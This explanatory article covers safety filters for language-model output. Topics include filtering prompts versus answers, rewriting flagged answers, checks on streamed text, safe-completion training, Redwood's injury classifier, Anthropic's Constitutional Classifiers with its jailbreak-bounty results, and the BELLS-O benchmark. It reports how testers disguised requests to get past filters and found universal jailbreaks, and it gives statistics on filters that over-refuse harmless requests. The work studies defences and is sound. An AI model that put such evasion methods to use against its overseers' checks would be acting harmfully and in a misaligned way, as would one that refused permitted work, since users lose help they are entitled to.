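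The medical advice passes in either order, since a toxicity score can't detect it. A classifier trained to recognise dangerous advice might do better on the summary, which keeps the instruction but drops the praise. The third text shows a risk of scoring before summarising. The original is accurate, so even a perfect fact-checker would pass it, and no later step would catch the error that the summariser then introduces.

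The longer the output, the more it matters whether the user sees the summary or the full text. Suppose a model writes a 3,000-word camping guide that includes one sentence recommending a charcoal barbecue inside the tent for warmth, which can cause fatal carbon monoxide poisoning. A 60-word summary would probably omit that sentence, which makes a user who reads only the summary safer. But if a classifier scores the summary and the service then shows the user the full guide, the omission hides the danger from the filter.

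In principle, a classifier can never do better with a summary than with the original, because it could summarise the original itself. In practice, classifiers have length limits and make mistakes when a text is long or cluttered, so a good summary can help. Anthropic's monitoring system has to use summaries at its second stage, because hundreds of full interactions would not fit into a single model call. At the first stage, the model that assigns a level of harm receives the original, so it doesn't have to rely on a summary.

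A developer could score both the original answer and its summary, and flag the answer if either score is too high. In an invented case with 1,000 harmful answers in a million, scoring the originals might catch 800 and scoring the summaries 700, with 600 caught by both, for a total of 900. But if each check wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless answers, and no harmless answer is flagged by both, the false alarms double from 4,995 to 9,990. Precision falls from about 14% for the originals alone to about 8%. The service also has to pay for a summary of every answer, even when it never shows the summary.

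Neither Krasitskii and colleagues nor Sumers and colleagues tested how often the order changes a filter's decision. The closest work may be an earlier study in *PeerJ Computer Science*, where Krasitskii and other researchers analysed the sentiment of summarised texts in several languages. Krasitskii and colleagues cite it as evidence that all types of summariser weaken emotional tone. That would be a reason to expect lower scores after summarising, but the evidence concerns tone, not harm.

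A simple, direct test would be to take answers that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, score each answer and its summary with the same classifiers, and compare recall and false positive rates. People would need to label the summaries separately, because a summary of a harmful answer may be harmless, and a summary of an accurate answer may be false.

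## Should a flagged answer be blocked or rewritten?

Once a filter flags an answer, the service has to decide what the user sees instead. If it blocks an answer about a clogged drain, the user is told only that the service can't help. A second model might instead rewrite the answer to suggest a plunger and warn against mixing cleaning products.

Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and the AI research company Goodfire compared these options by what the user ends up seeing. They measured Usefulness, the share of conversations in which the user sees a harmless and relevant answer, and Harmful Exposure, the share in which the user sees a harmful one. A blocked answer counts towards neither. A stock refusal from the model, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request", counts as irrelevant, but a refusal that refers to the user's request counts as relevant.

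### Filtering the prompt or the answer

The main test used the 1,250 hand-labelled conversations, each with one prompt and one answer. The prompts concerned sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and ranged from safe to highly severe. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 answered 961. The filter was Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. A text counted as harmful if annotators rated its severity medium or high.

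Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of requests to a chatbot. GPT-5 wrote the answers, a small public classifier filtered them, and language models graded the results. About half of these prompts were in the classifier's training data, but the arrangements ranked in the same order on the rest.

| Arrangement | Usefulness, Microsoft test | Harmful Exposure, Microsoft test | Usefulness, ToxicChat | Harmful Exposure, ToxicChat |
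|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Filter the prompt | 47.84% | 1.28% | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Filter the answer | 85.68% | 2.40% | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Filter both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 83.20% | 0.19% |
| Filter the answer and rewrite | 95.04% | 2.40% | 95.99% | 0.62% |

Filtering the prompt lowers Usefulness so much because it blocks requests that the model would have handled well. In the Microsoft test, 618 prompts were harmful, but the model gave a harmful answer to only 37 of them. In the other 581 cases it refused, corrected a false claim or otherwise replied safely.

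The prompt filter prevented more harmful answers than the answer filter. In counts calculated from the percentages, the prompt filter blocked 622 conversations and let through 16 of the 46 harmful answers. The answer filter blocked 120 and let through 30. Using both filters let through 12. A developer who added the prompt filter to the answer filter would therefore prevent 18 more harmful answers but lose 498 useful ones, or about 28 useful answers for each harmful one prevented.

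Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm. Hu and colleagues suggest setting a ceiling on Harmful Exposure and choosing the most useful arrangement that stays under it. Among the arrangements that only block, a ceiling of 3% in this test would favour filtering the answer, 2% would favour filtering the prompt, and 1% would require filtering both. None could meet a ceiling of 0.5%.

Nine of the 46 harmful answers were responses to harmless prompts, so a prompt filter would have little chance of stopping them. In one case, the user remarked that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and GPT-4 explained how it crushed fingers and broke bones. Annotators rated the answer as medium violence. Many readers would accept the same passage in an encyclopedia, so the count of 46 reflects a fairly strict policy.

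The choice made much less difference in a replay of live traffic from a Microsoft product. The reported rates imply about 224 blocks and 118 harmful answers shown to users with both filters, compared with about 172 blocks and 120 harmful answers with the answer filter alone. The difference of two harmful answers means very little, because the harm labels came from an unchecked automatic grader.

### What rewriting recovers

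Only 16 of the 120 answers that the filter flagged in the Microsoft test were harmful. With rewriting, 117 of the 120 users got a reply that human reviewers judged safe and relevant. The filter flagged the other three rewrites, and the system blocked them.

The filter missed 30 harmful answers, and rewriting could not fix them because unflagged answers go straight to the user. Harmful Exposure was therefore 2.40% whether the system blocked or rewrote flagged answers, though a better filter could have lowered it.

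The published figures also imply that all 104 harmless answers were relevant before rewriting. Without a filter, 1,175 conversations were useful, and blocking reduced this to 1,071. Rewriting therefore mostly recovered acceptable text that the filter had wrongly flagged. It produced only 13 more useful conversations than showing every answer unaltered.

Many of the 117 replies were refusals rather than rewritten answers. In the chosen design, a small classifier decides from the user's prompt whether to refuse or rewrite, another identifies the subject, and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, writes the new text. The system sent 83 of the 120 flagged answers for a tailored refusal and the other 37 for a rewrite. At most 16 of the 83 could have been harmful, so it sent at least 67 harmless, relevant answers to be replaced by refusals.

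In one such case, a user claimed that Hindus were less successful because they were unintelligent. The original answer rebutted this with evidence about education, discrimination and economic opportunity. The replacement cited a policy against harmful stereotypes and suggested looking at reliable data. Both versions received the top score for relevance, so the Usefulness measure showed no loss.

Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 of the replacements by hand. Rewrites averaged 248 words, down from 382 in the original answers, and refusals averaged 61, down from 326. When one user asked for fetish dating apps, the rewrite dropped the apps' names and referred vaguely to "alternative lifestyles", but it kept sound advice about privacy and meeting strangers in public. More seriously, some replacements on subjects close to self-harm left out crisis helplines that the original answers had included.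 The records don't show how often this happened.

The way Hu and colleagues tuned the rewriter may explain some of this. A program tried many versions of its instructions and kept those that produced the best-scoring replies. In the ToxicChat version, the score was

0.6 × (passes the filter) + 0.3 × relevance + 0.1 × harmlessness

with penalties for empty replies, harmful replies and refusals disguised as rewrites. Passing the filter thus counted twice as much as relevance, and nothing in the formula specifically rewarded keeping a helpline number. A reply that offers a suicide helpline usually has to mention suicide, which could itself raise the filter's score. For this subject a fixed message with a helpline may be safer than a free rewrite, because the developer can check its wording in advance.

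A usefulness score can also count replies that help nobody. Hu and colleagues tested two versions on ToxicChat, one that had to rewrite every flagged answer and one that could refuse instead. An automatic judge found that 46% of the first version's rewrites were actually refusals, compared with 21% of the second's. Yet the first version turned 200 of the 230 flagged answers into "useful" ones, while the second turned 194.

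None of the 117 replies contained harmful text, which is encouraging, but at most 16 of them replaced a harmful answer. A rewriter that failed on one harmful answer in six would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 16 right. Hu and colleagues also tried ten other designs, and an automatic grader found one or two harmful rewrites from each of five of them, which blocking would have prevented.

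Rewriting also takes time. The chosen design took 0.47 seconds on average to classify a flagged conversation and write the new reply. Using a language model for the classification raised this to 13.8 seconds, and designs in which GPT-5 wrote the reply took over 17 seconds. These times exclude writing the original answer and checking the two versions. A single call to Microsoft's filter took between one and two seconds on average, much of it network delay.

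Harmful requests were far more common in the Microsoft test than on a public service, so its percentages don't apply there. Every conversation was in English and had only one exchange, which leaves out harm that develops over a longer conversation. Both filters were better suited to short, prompt-like text. Prompts in the Microsoft test averaged 19 words and answers averaged 205, which may help explain why the filter missed so many harmful answers.

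The weakness was clearer when Hu and colleagues counted only the highest severity level as harmful, for both the filter and the human labels. The answer filter blocked about 22 answers, but the reported rates imply that these included none of the seven that people had rated most severe. A filter built for long answers could change the comparison considerably.

### Holding text back or taking it away

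Hu and colleagues' system checks a complete answer, which conflicts with streaming, where users see text as the model writes it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for its Guardrails toolkit, explains that by default the user waits until every check has finished. Developers can instead show the text immediately and check it in parallel, but prohibited content may then appear briefly before the filter reacts.

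Users wait noticeably longer for the first words of an answer without streaming. In 20 requests to GPT-4o through NVIDIA's filtering software, the first words appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it, according to the company's *Working with Streaming Output*. But the faster configuration sent text to the user before checking it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* explains that developers can instead have the software check each batch of tokens before sending it, so that the user never receives a batch that fails. Each check includes the end of the previous batch, because a harmful passage may cross the boundary.

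Microsoft and Amazon offer similar choices. The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a default mode that holds back each portion of text until the filter has checked it. An optional faster mode displays text immediately, and Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. Half of the answers in Hu and colleagues' Microsoft test were shorter than 988 characters, so a typical answer could appear in full before the warning arrived. Microsoft recommends that developers then redact the text or show the user safety information.

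AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* adds that Amazon's faster mode cannot mask sensitive information. Masking a phone number would be of limited use once the user had read it, as would deleting the drain advice, since the user could still remember which two products to mix.

Withdrawing an answer also makes a false alarm more frustrating, because users can see what they have lost. In a forum thread titled *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, people who use Google's website for developers describe finished answers vanishing from the screen. One had been translating their own writing. Others complain that the erased answers still counted towards their daily quota, and that the same request often succeeded on a second or third attempt. One user guesses that at least 70% of the blocks were mistaken. These are unverified complaints from annoyed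 customers, so they can't show how often Google's filter makes mistakes.

Researchers have tried to shorten the delay by checking unfinished answers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial as it arrives. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) argues that filters built for complete answers stop harmful text late, and trains a monitor on 29,000 prompts and answers with labels for individual tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tries to forecast whether an answer will become harmful.

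An unfinished answer can be misleading. "Mixing bleach with ammonia" might continue "will clear the drain" or "gives off poisonous gas", and a filter that reacts to those four words would block the warning as well as the dangerous advice. To make its decisions steadier, *Predict, Don't React* counts an answer as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row, a rule it takes from Qwen3Guard.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead. The system holds each new sentence in a hidden buffer and judges it together with the prompt and everything the model has written so far. The model writes the next sentence during this check, so the user sees text roughly one sentence late. If a model recommended bleach in one sentence and an acid-based cleaner in the next, the system could release the first sentence and stop the second before the user saw the dangerous combination.

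Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences. It also flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. On one external set, WildGuardTest, it caught 83% of unsafe answers at the first sentence, compared with 34% for the token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard, with similar false positive rates. On another set, SentGuard wrongly flagged 15% of safe answers.

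The more often a filter checks an answer, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If each check of a safe answer had an independent 0.5% chance of a mistake, a filter that checked after every sentence would stop about 10% of safe 20-sentence answers. The rate can be much higher, even for a classifier that works well on complete answers. On a set that Yu and colleagues built, the version of Qwen3Guard for complete answers had an F1 score of 95.3%, but when it read the same kind of material sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point.

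Streaming also limits what a rewriting step can do. Once a user has read three sentences, a second model can change only what follows, and the new text has to fit what came before. A developer who wants to rewrite whole answers must therefore either delay them or replace text the user may already have read.

### Training the model to give the safe part

Rewriting repairs a finished draft, but a model can also be trained to write an acceptable version from the start. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent a request seemed to reveal. The paper compares two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 supplied the details for the one that resembled an engineering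 exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request sounded innocent. It explained why, pointed the user to safety standards and certified equipment, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. OpenAI calls this a safe completion. The model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without usable detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

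During training, one model scores each answer's safety s from 0 to 1, according to how far it complies with OpenAI's policy. Another scores its helpfulness h on the same scale and gives credit for useful alternatives as well as for doing what the user asked. The reward is

r = h × s

The table applies this to a question about how car thieves work, with invented scores.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
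|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An overview of common methods | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| The same overview with one slightly too specific detail | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can compensate for a severe violation. But the answer in the last row earns the highest reward despite a mild violation, so the formula doesn't strictly keep the model within the policy. In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues found a small loss of safety on malicious requests about illegal activity, although they think the additional failures were probably less severe. The experiment doesn't show whether the formula caused these failures.

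That experiment compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's more helpful in 30%.

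GPT-5 also did better than o3, with 90% of its answers rated safe compared with 85% of o3's, but the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as posing moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Lower severity matters because some unsafe answers remain under either method.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and part of the improvement in helpfulness comes from how it was measured. The automatic grader gave a bare refusal the lowest score, so a model that explained its refusals would score higher even if users still couldn't do what they wanted. The human comparisons are better evidence because the reviewers could decide for themselves which answer was more helpful.

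Safe-completion training doesn't rely on a filter, so it could prevent some harmful answers of the kind that Microsoft's filter missed. A company that uses another developer's model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can add a rewriting step, even to a model that already gives safe completions.

Hu and colleagues' test may have come close to that combination, since most of its answers came from GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5. The researchers suggest that filtering the answer preserved so much Usefulness because the models had already handled most harmful requests safely. A model with weaker safety training would produce more harmful drafts. If the filter still missed about two-thirds of them, the case for blocking some prompts before the model answers would be much stronger.

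## How reliable can a trained filter be made?

Microsoft's filter, which missed most of the harmful answers in Hu and colleagues' test, covers several kinds of harm. A developer concerned with one kind can train a filter for it, search for harmful texts it misses, and retrain it on them. Redwood Research tried this with injuries in stories, and Anthropic later built filters against instructions for weapons of mass destruction.

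### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood's attempt to build a filter that would never let a certain mistake through. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which a classifier had to reject if a character was injured in it. Fictional injuries stood in for real catastrophes. Ordinary readers can usually recognise an injury, so the rule was simpler than those AI Dungeon had to enforce.

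The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 continuations that people had labelled. They then ran three rounds in which contractors looked for injuries that the classifier scored below 5%, people checked the labels, and the researchers retrained the classifier with the new examples mixed into the training data. The contractors wrote the first batch unaided, GPT-3 produced the second by paraphrasing the first, and the contractors used an editing tool for the third. The rounds added about 19,000 training examples.

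In use, the filter's threshold was far stricter than 5%. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. The final classifier rejected any continuation to which it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury. It wrongly rejected 24.5% of harmless continuations, but the story model could write another. Readers preferred the filtered continuation in 49.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

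Such a strict threshold would make a general assistant less useful. For example, someone who asks how to treat a burn needs an answer that mentions an injury, and a filter like Redwood's might reject every such answer.

On 100,033 new continuations, the final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 that contained injuries, a recall of 99.9%. But the original classifier, trained without any of the contractors' examples, also missed two. Most of the reliability therefore came from the threshold, and the extra training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories.

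Two misses are also too few to pin down the true miss rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than a share p of harmful texts. If it misses none of n examples, n must be large enough that

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

which means that n is about 3/p. For a miss rate of one in a million, the developer would need three million injurious continuations. At the rate in Redwood's test, people would have to read more than 120 million continuations to find that many.

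Deliberate search finds failures much faster than random sampling. Only about one in 37,000 of the continuations that passed the final filter contained an injury, yet contractors with the editing tool took an average of 26 minutes to produce one that got through, compared with 13 minutes against the original classifier. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The extra training roughly doubled the time needed, which is a real improvement but still a small obstacle to a determined person.

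The failures that contractors found also became milder. In the worst of ten examples that got past the original classifier, a character pointed out that a hand was someone's "only one". The worst of ten that got past the final classifier implied that a character's father had died earlier. One researcher rated these examples without knowing which classifier each had got past.

Redwood's researchers later said that their first public account had been too positive and that they regretted the misleading impression it gave of what they had achieved. One of them had spent about 40 minutes on a passage in which a character unmistakably dies a gruesome death, and the final classifier scored it 0.10%, low enough to pass.

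The researchers also found that the classifier had failed to learn from its hardest examples. They tested it on examples that contractors had made with the tool, which they had kept out of training. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of these as safe, although people had labelled most of them injurious. The training seems to have pushed some scores just above the very low working threshold without teaching the classifier to recognise the injuries.

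The researchers blamed several of their own choices. They used a small classifier, retrained it too rarely, and wrote instructions that rewarded low scores rather than serious injuries, so the contractors mostly supplied borderline cases. They also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of the contractors' editing, which would help it in their tests but not elsewhere. They concluded that high reliability would be hard to achieve, but did not rule it out.

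### A written policy and synthetic examples

Redwood relied on people to write and label hard examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that gets most of its examples from a language model. It has three steps:

1. Anthropic writes a policy, which it calls a constitution, that describes allowed and forbidden content. A recipe for mustard is allowed, for instance, while a recipe for mustard gas is not.
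2. Claude uses the policy to write large numbers of prompts and answers of both kinds. Further versions put them into other languages and styles.
3. Anthropic trains one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers. It adds harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false alarms.

If the company changes the policy, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting for people to write thousands of texts. Their performance still depends on how closely the synthetic examples match what real users ask. The answer classifier scores the text as the model writes it, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

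People try to get past such filters by disguising a harmful request, its answer or both. To test the classifiers, Anthropic generated 10,000 prompts of this kind and gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share that succeeded was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The model with classifiers needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone.

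The 4.4% success rate is an average over one set of synthetic prompts, and a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, 50 attempts would give about an 89% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, however. One answer is also seldom enough to build a weapon, so Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work for most or all of a set of dangerous questions.

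Before that test, Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards of up to $15,000 to attack a stricter prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a single strategy that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic then put a system with the classifiers online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their strategies universal and another borderline. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, an advantage that real attackers lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could have retrained them after the first success.

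### Why the question matters

Suppose a model answers, "Use twice as much and leave it overnight." This is good advice if the user asked about a marinade, and dangerous if the user asked how to poison someone. A classifier that reads only the answer can't tell the two cases apart. If 999 of every 1,000 such answers are about cooking, the classifier can either miss the dangerous one or block all 1,000.

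A separate prompt classifier solves only part of the problem. As in Hu and colleagues' test, it can block requests the model would have handled safely. It can also pass a request whose purpose becomes clear only once the answer begins.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. It scores the prompt first, then scores each new batch of the answer together with everything before it. Anthropic's existing prompt classifier also worked well on exchanges, so Anthropic did not have to develop special training for this.

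The company again paid outsiders to attack the systems, this time by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one strategy got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a rebuilt version of the older system, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Refusals in ordinary use also fell by almost half.

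Some of this improvement may have come from using a more capable model rather than from seeing the question, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The older system used a small model to read the answers, while the exchange classifier used a larger one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both prompts and answers. The larger model also made the exchange classifier 50% more expensive to run than the older system.

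### A cheap check before an expensive one

To cut the cost, Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front, as OpenAI had done for GPT-5. It sends doubtful exchanges to the full classifier, which makes the decision. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running each classifier on everything, and the cheap one passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the total is

cost = C₁ + f × C₂

In Anthropic's first version, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the full classifier and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. The total was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything. The first-stage classifier accounted for 77% of that total, so any large further saving had to come from there.

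The lightweight first stage can use a low threshold, but any harmful exchange it misses never reaches the full classifier. If the first stage catches 96% of harmful exchanges and the full classifier catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches about 91%.

### Reading the model's activations

The final version uses a probe for the stage that uses less compute. A probe is a small classifier that works like the toy bleach classifier, but its inputs are the model's activations instead of the presence or absence of words.

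The probe adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had tested this approach on prompts alone. Their probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that cost 2% as much to run as the main model. The method of combining the scores for individual tokens made a large difference. A plain average did badly on long texts, where a short dangerous passage barely affects it. A moving average worked better:

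new average = 0.5 × current token's score + 0.5 × previous average

The probe's final score is the highest value that the moving average reaches. Suppose five consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token text score 0.95 and all the others score 0.01. The plain average is about 0.015, so the dangerous passage would not be flagged. The moving average climbs from 0.01 to 0.48, 0.72, 0.83, 0.89 and 0.92, which is above a threshold of 0.5. If only one token had scored 0.95, the moving average would have peaked at 0.48, below the threshold.

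The 2026 probe also has to judge unfinished answers, although each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful and a harmless answer might both begin "First, rinse the flask with water." Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that opening towards 0.5, because half of the examples that contain it have the label "harmful". Anthropic instead gives each position t in the text a weight that depends on its raw score z, averaged over 16 tokens:

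weight at t = e^(z at t) / sum of e^z over all positions

If the raw scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 2, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high score when it arrives. In a harmless exchange, a high score at any position gets most of the weight and leads to a large penalty. This suits a filter that stops an answer as soon as the score is too high.

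When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it too. The system adds 55% of the probe's raw score to 45% of the classifier's. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, a combination of this kind worked better than either part alone, and better than two separate classifiers together, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic chose the best weights using the same recordings, which may slightly overstate the result, but equal weights did almost as well. Used alone, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which matters to researchers and students.

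Cunningham and colleagues warned that nobody had yet attacked their probes directly. In the 2026 tests, outsiders attacked the complete system, including the probe, so those results are better evidence of how well the system resists attack.

### Comparing the four versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the following figures for each version. Compute is relative to the older pair of classifiers, and the vulnerability figure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries.

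| Version | Computing cost | Vulnerabilities | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifier with a cheaper one in front | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the clearest result. The probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier and uses almost no computing itself, so the formula gives about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the previous version, which is the eightfold reduction in the table. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% of the model's own. This fits the older figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

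The vulnerability rates are much less certain because they rest on few discoveries. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version, in about 198,000 queries. If that version had been as vulnerable as the oldest one, a gap this large would have arisen by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three versions that read the exchange, taken together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, and chance would produce such a gap only about 5% of the time. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic changed four of the eight questions and raised the rewards before testing the last two versions.

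No participant found a universal jailbreak for either of those versions, but experts outside the reward programme found some for the version with a classifier that uses less compute in front, after substantial effort and with automated tools. The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. This shows that it is hard to break, but a longer or better-equipped search might succeed, as one did on the sixth day of the public demonstration.

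Two refusal figures for the older pair differ, perhaps because they measure different things. In 2025, Anthropic reported that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, with a large margin of error. The later figure, 0.073%, is the share of all queries that Anthropic's rebuilt version of the pair refused in its first week of use. The company had set that version's threshold to refuse 0.1% of exchanges from WildChat.

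Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals for the new system, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the paper's own baseline of 0.073%, the drop is just under a third, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two before it. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system would have refused during a month when it scored live traffic without blocking anything. Some of the queries it flagged may have been harmful, so the figure is not strictly a false positive rate.

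All these results come from Anthropic, which built the system, set the questions and counted the successes, though outsiders did much of the attacking. In the paper, Anthropic thanks the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions, but gives no separate results from them. Anthropic also found during testing that ordinary software bugs could let harmful answers through, however well the classifier was trained.

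### An independent comparison

*BELLS-O* compares 33 filters from 17 developers, and none of its authors sells one. It leaves out Constitutional Classifiers because other companies cannot install them separately, so its results don't test Anthropic's claims. The researchers tested 23 output filters on 1,000 harmful answers in ten categories and 300 harmless ones, each with its prompt. These filters included both specialised classifiers and general language models asked only to say whether an answer was harmful. The table shows ten of them, with costs for 1,000 answers processed one at a time.

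| Filter | Type | Recall | False positive rate | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.01 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s | $0.11 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Specialised | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s | $0.24 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
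| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.66 s | $0.39 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 s | $0.10 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | Specialised | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 s | Free |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 s | $0.03 |

The top five filters do not differ significantly in recall, so a developer can choose among them on the other columns. Qwen3Guard looks best for a chat service, because it is fast and raised no false alarms. These results are for its strict mode, which treats "controversial" answers as harmful. In its looser mode, recall drops to 88.8%. The delays somewhat favour filters that ran on the researchers' own computers, because their times exclude network delay.

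A false positive rate of 0.0% on 300 harmless answers is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.3%. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, as few as 7% of the answers Qwen3Guard flagged could then be harmful.

The harmful answers in BELLS-O were also unusually obvious. The researchers used clearly harmful requests, left out borderline ones, and had a model without safety training write the answers. OpenAI's Moderation API caught 69.9% of these answers but only 4.6% of the risky exchanges in the *YouthSafe* test, where much of the harm was gentle in tone. Filters that catch 95% of the harmful answers in BELLS-O would probably do worse on gently worded harm.

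Even on plain cases, a filter's average catch rate can hide large differences between categories. OpenAI's Moderation API caught 93% of the answers about physical harm but 32% of those in a category covering scams, manipulation and misinformation. Llama Guard 4 caught 95% of the answers about weapons of mass destruction and 43% of those about cheating, plagiarism and spam. A developer therefore has to check the catch rate in the categories that matter for the product.

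The researchers noticed a problem similar to the one Redwood had suspected. In an early run on harmful prompts, a small model from Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of every other filter. A Mistral-based model had written some of those prompts, and the filter seemed to be responding to the related model's style. After another model paraphrased the prompts, the score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores barely changed. A Mistral-based model also wrote the original versions of all the answers in the output test, so Ministral's narrow lead there deserves some caution, although those answers were paraphrased too.

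Disguised prompts were much harder to judge. BELLS-O tested 19 systems on about 19,000 prompts, including harmless requests in the same disguises as harmful ones. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful ones but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones, so it was mostly detecting the disguise. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. Newer or larger models from the same company usually raised fewer false alarms but seldom caught more harmful prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but caught only about one percentage point more of the harmful ones.

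The wording of a general model's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. On undisguised prompts, replacing a one-line instruction with a longer policy raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. BELLS-O used the short instruction for every general model, so its rankings understate how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 can perform with the longer policy.

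## Could any output filter catch everything?

Even the best filters in BELLS-O missed some plainly harmful answers, and testers found at least one serious gap in every version of Anthropic's classifiers. More training might narrow such gaps, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient filter can close them completely.

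### The theorem in words

For every language model, there is a second model that runs about as fast, and a standard of harm under which nearly all of the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart. An efficient filter that lets the first model's answers through must therefore also let the second's through, even if the filter takes longer to run than the model it checks.

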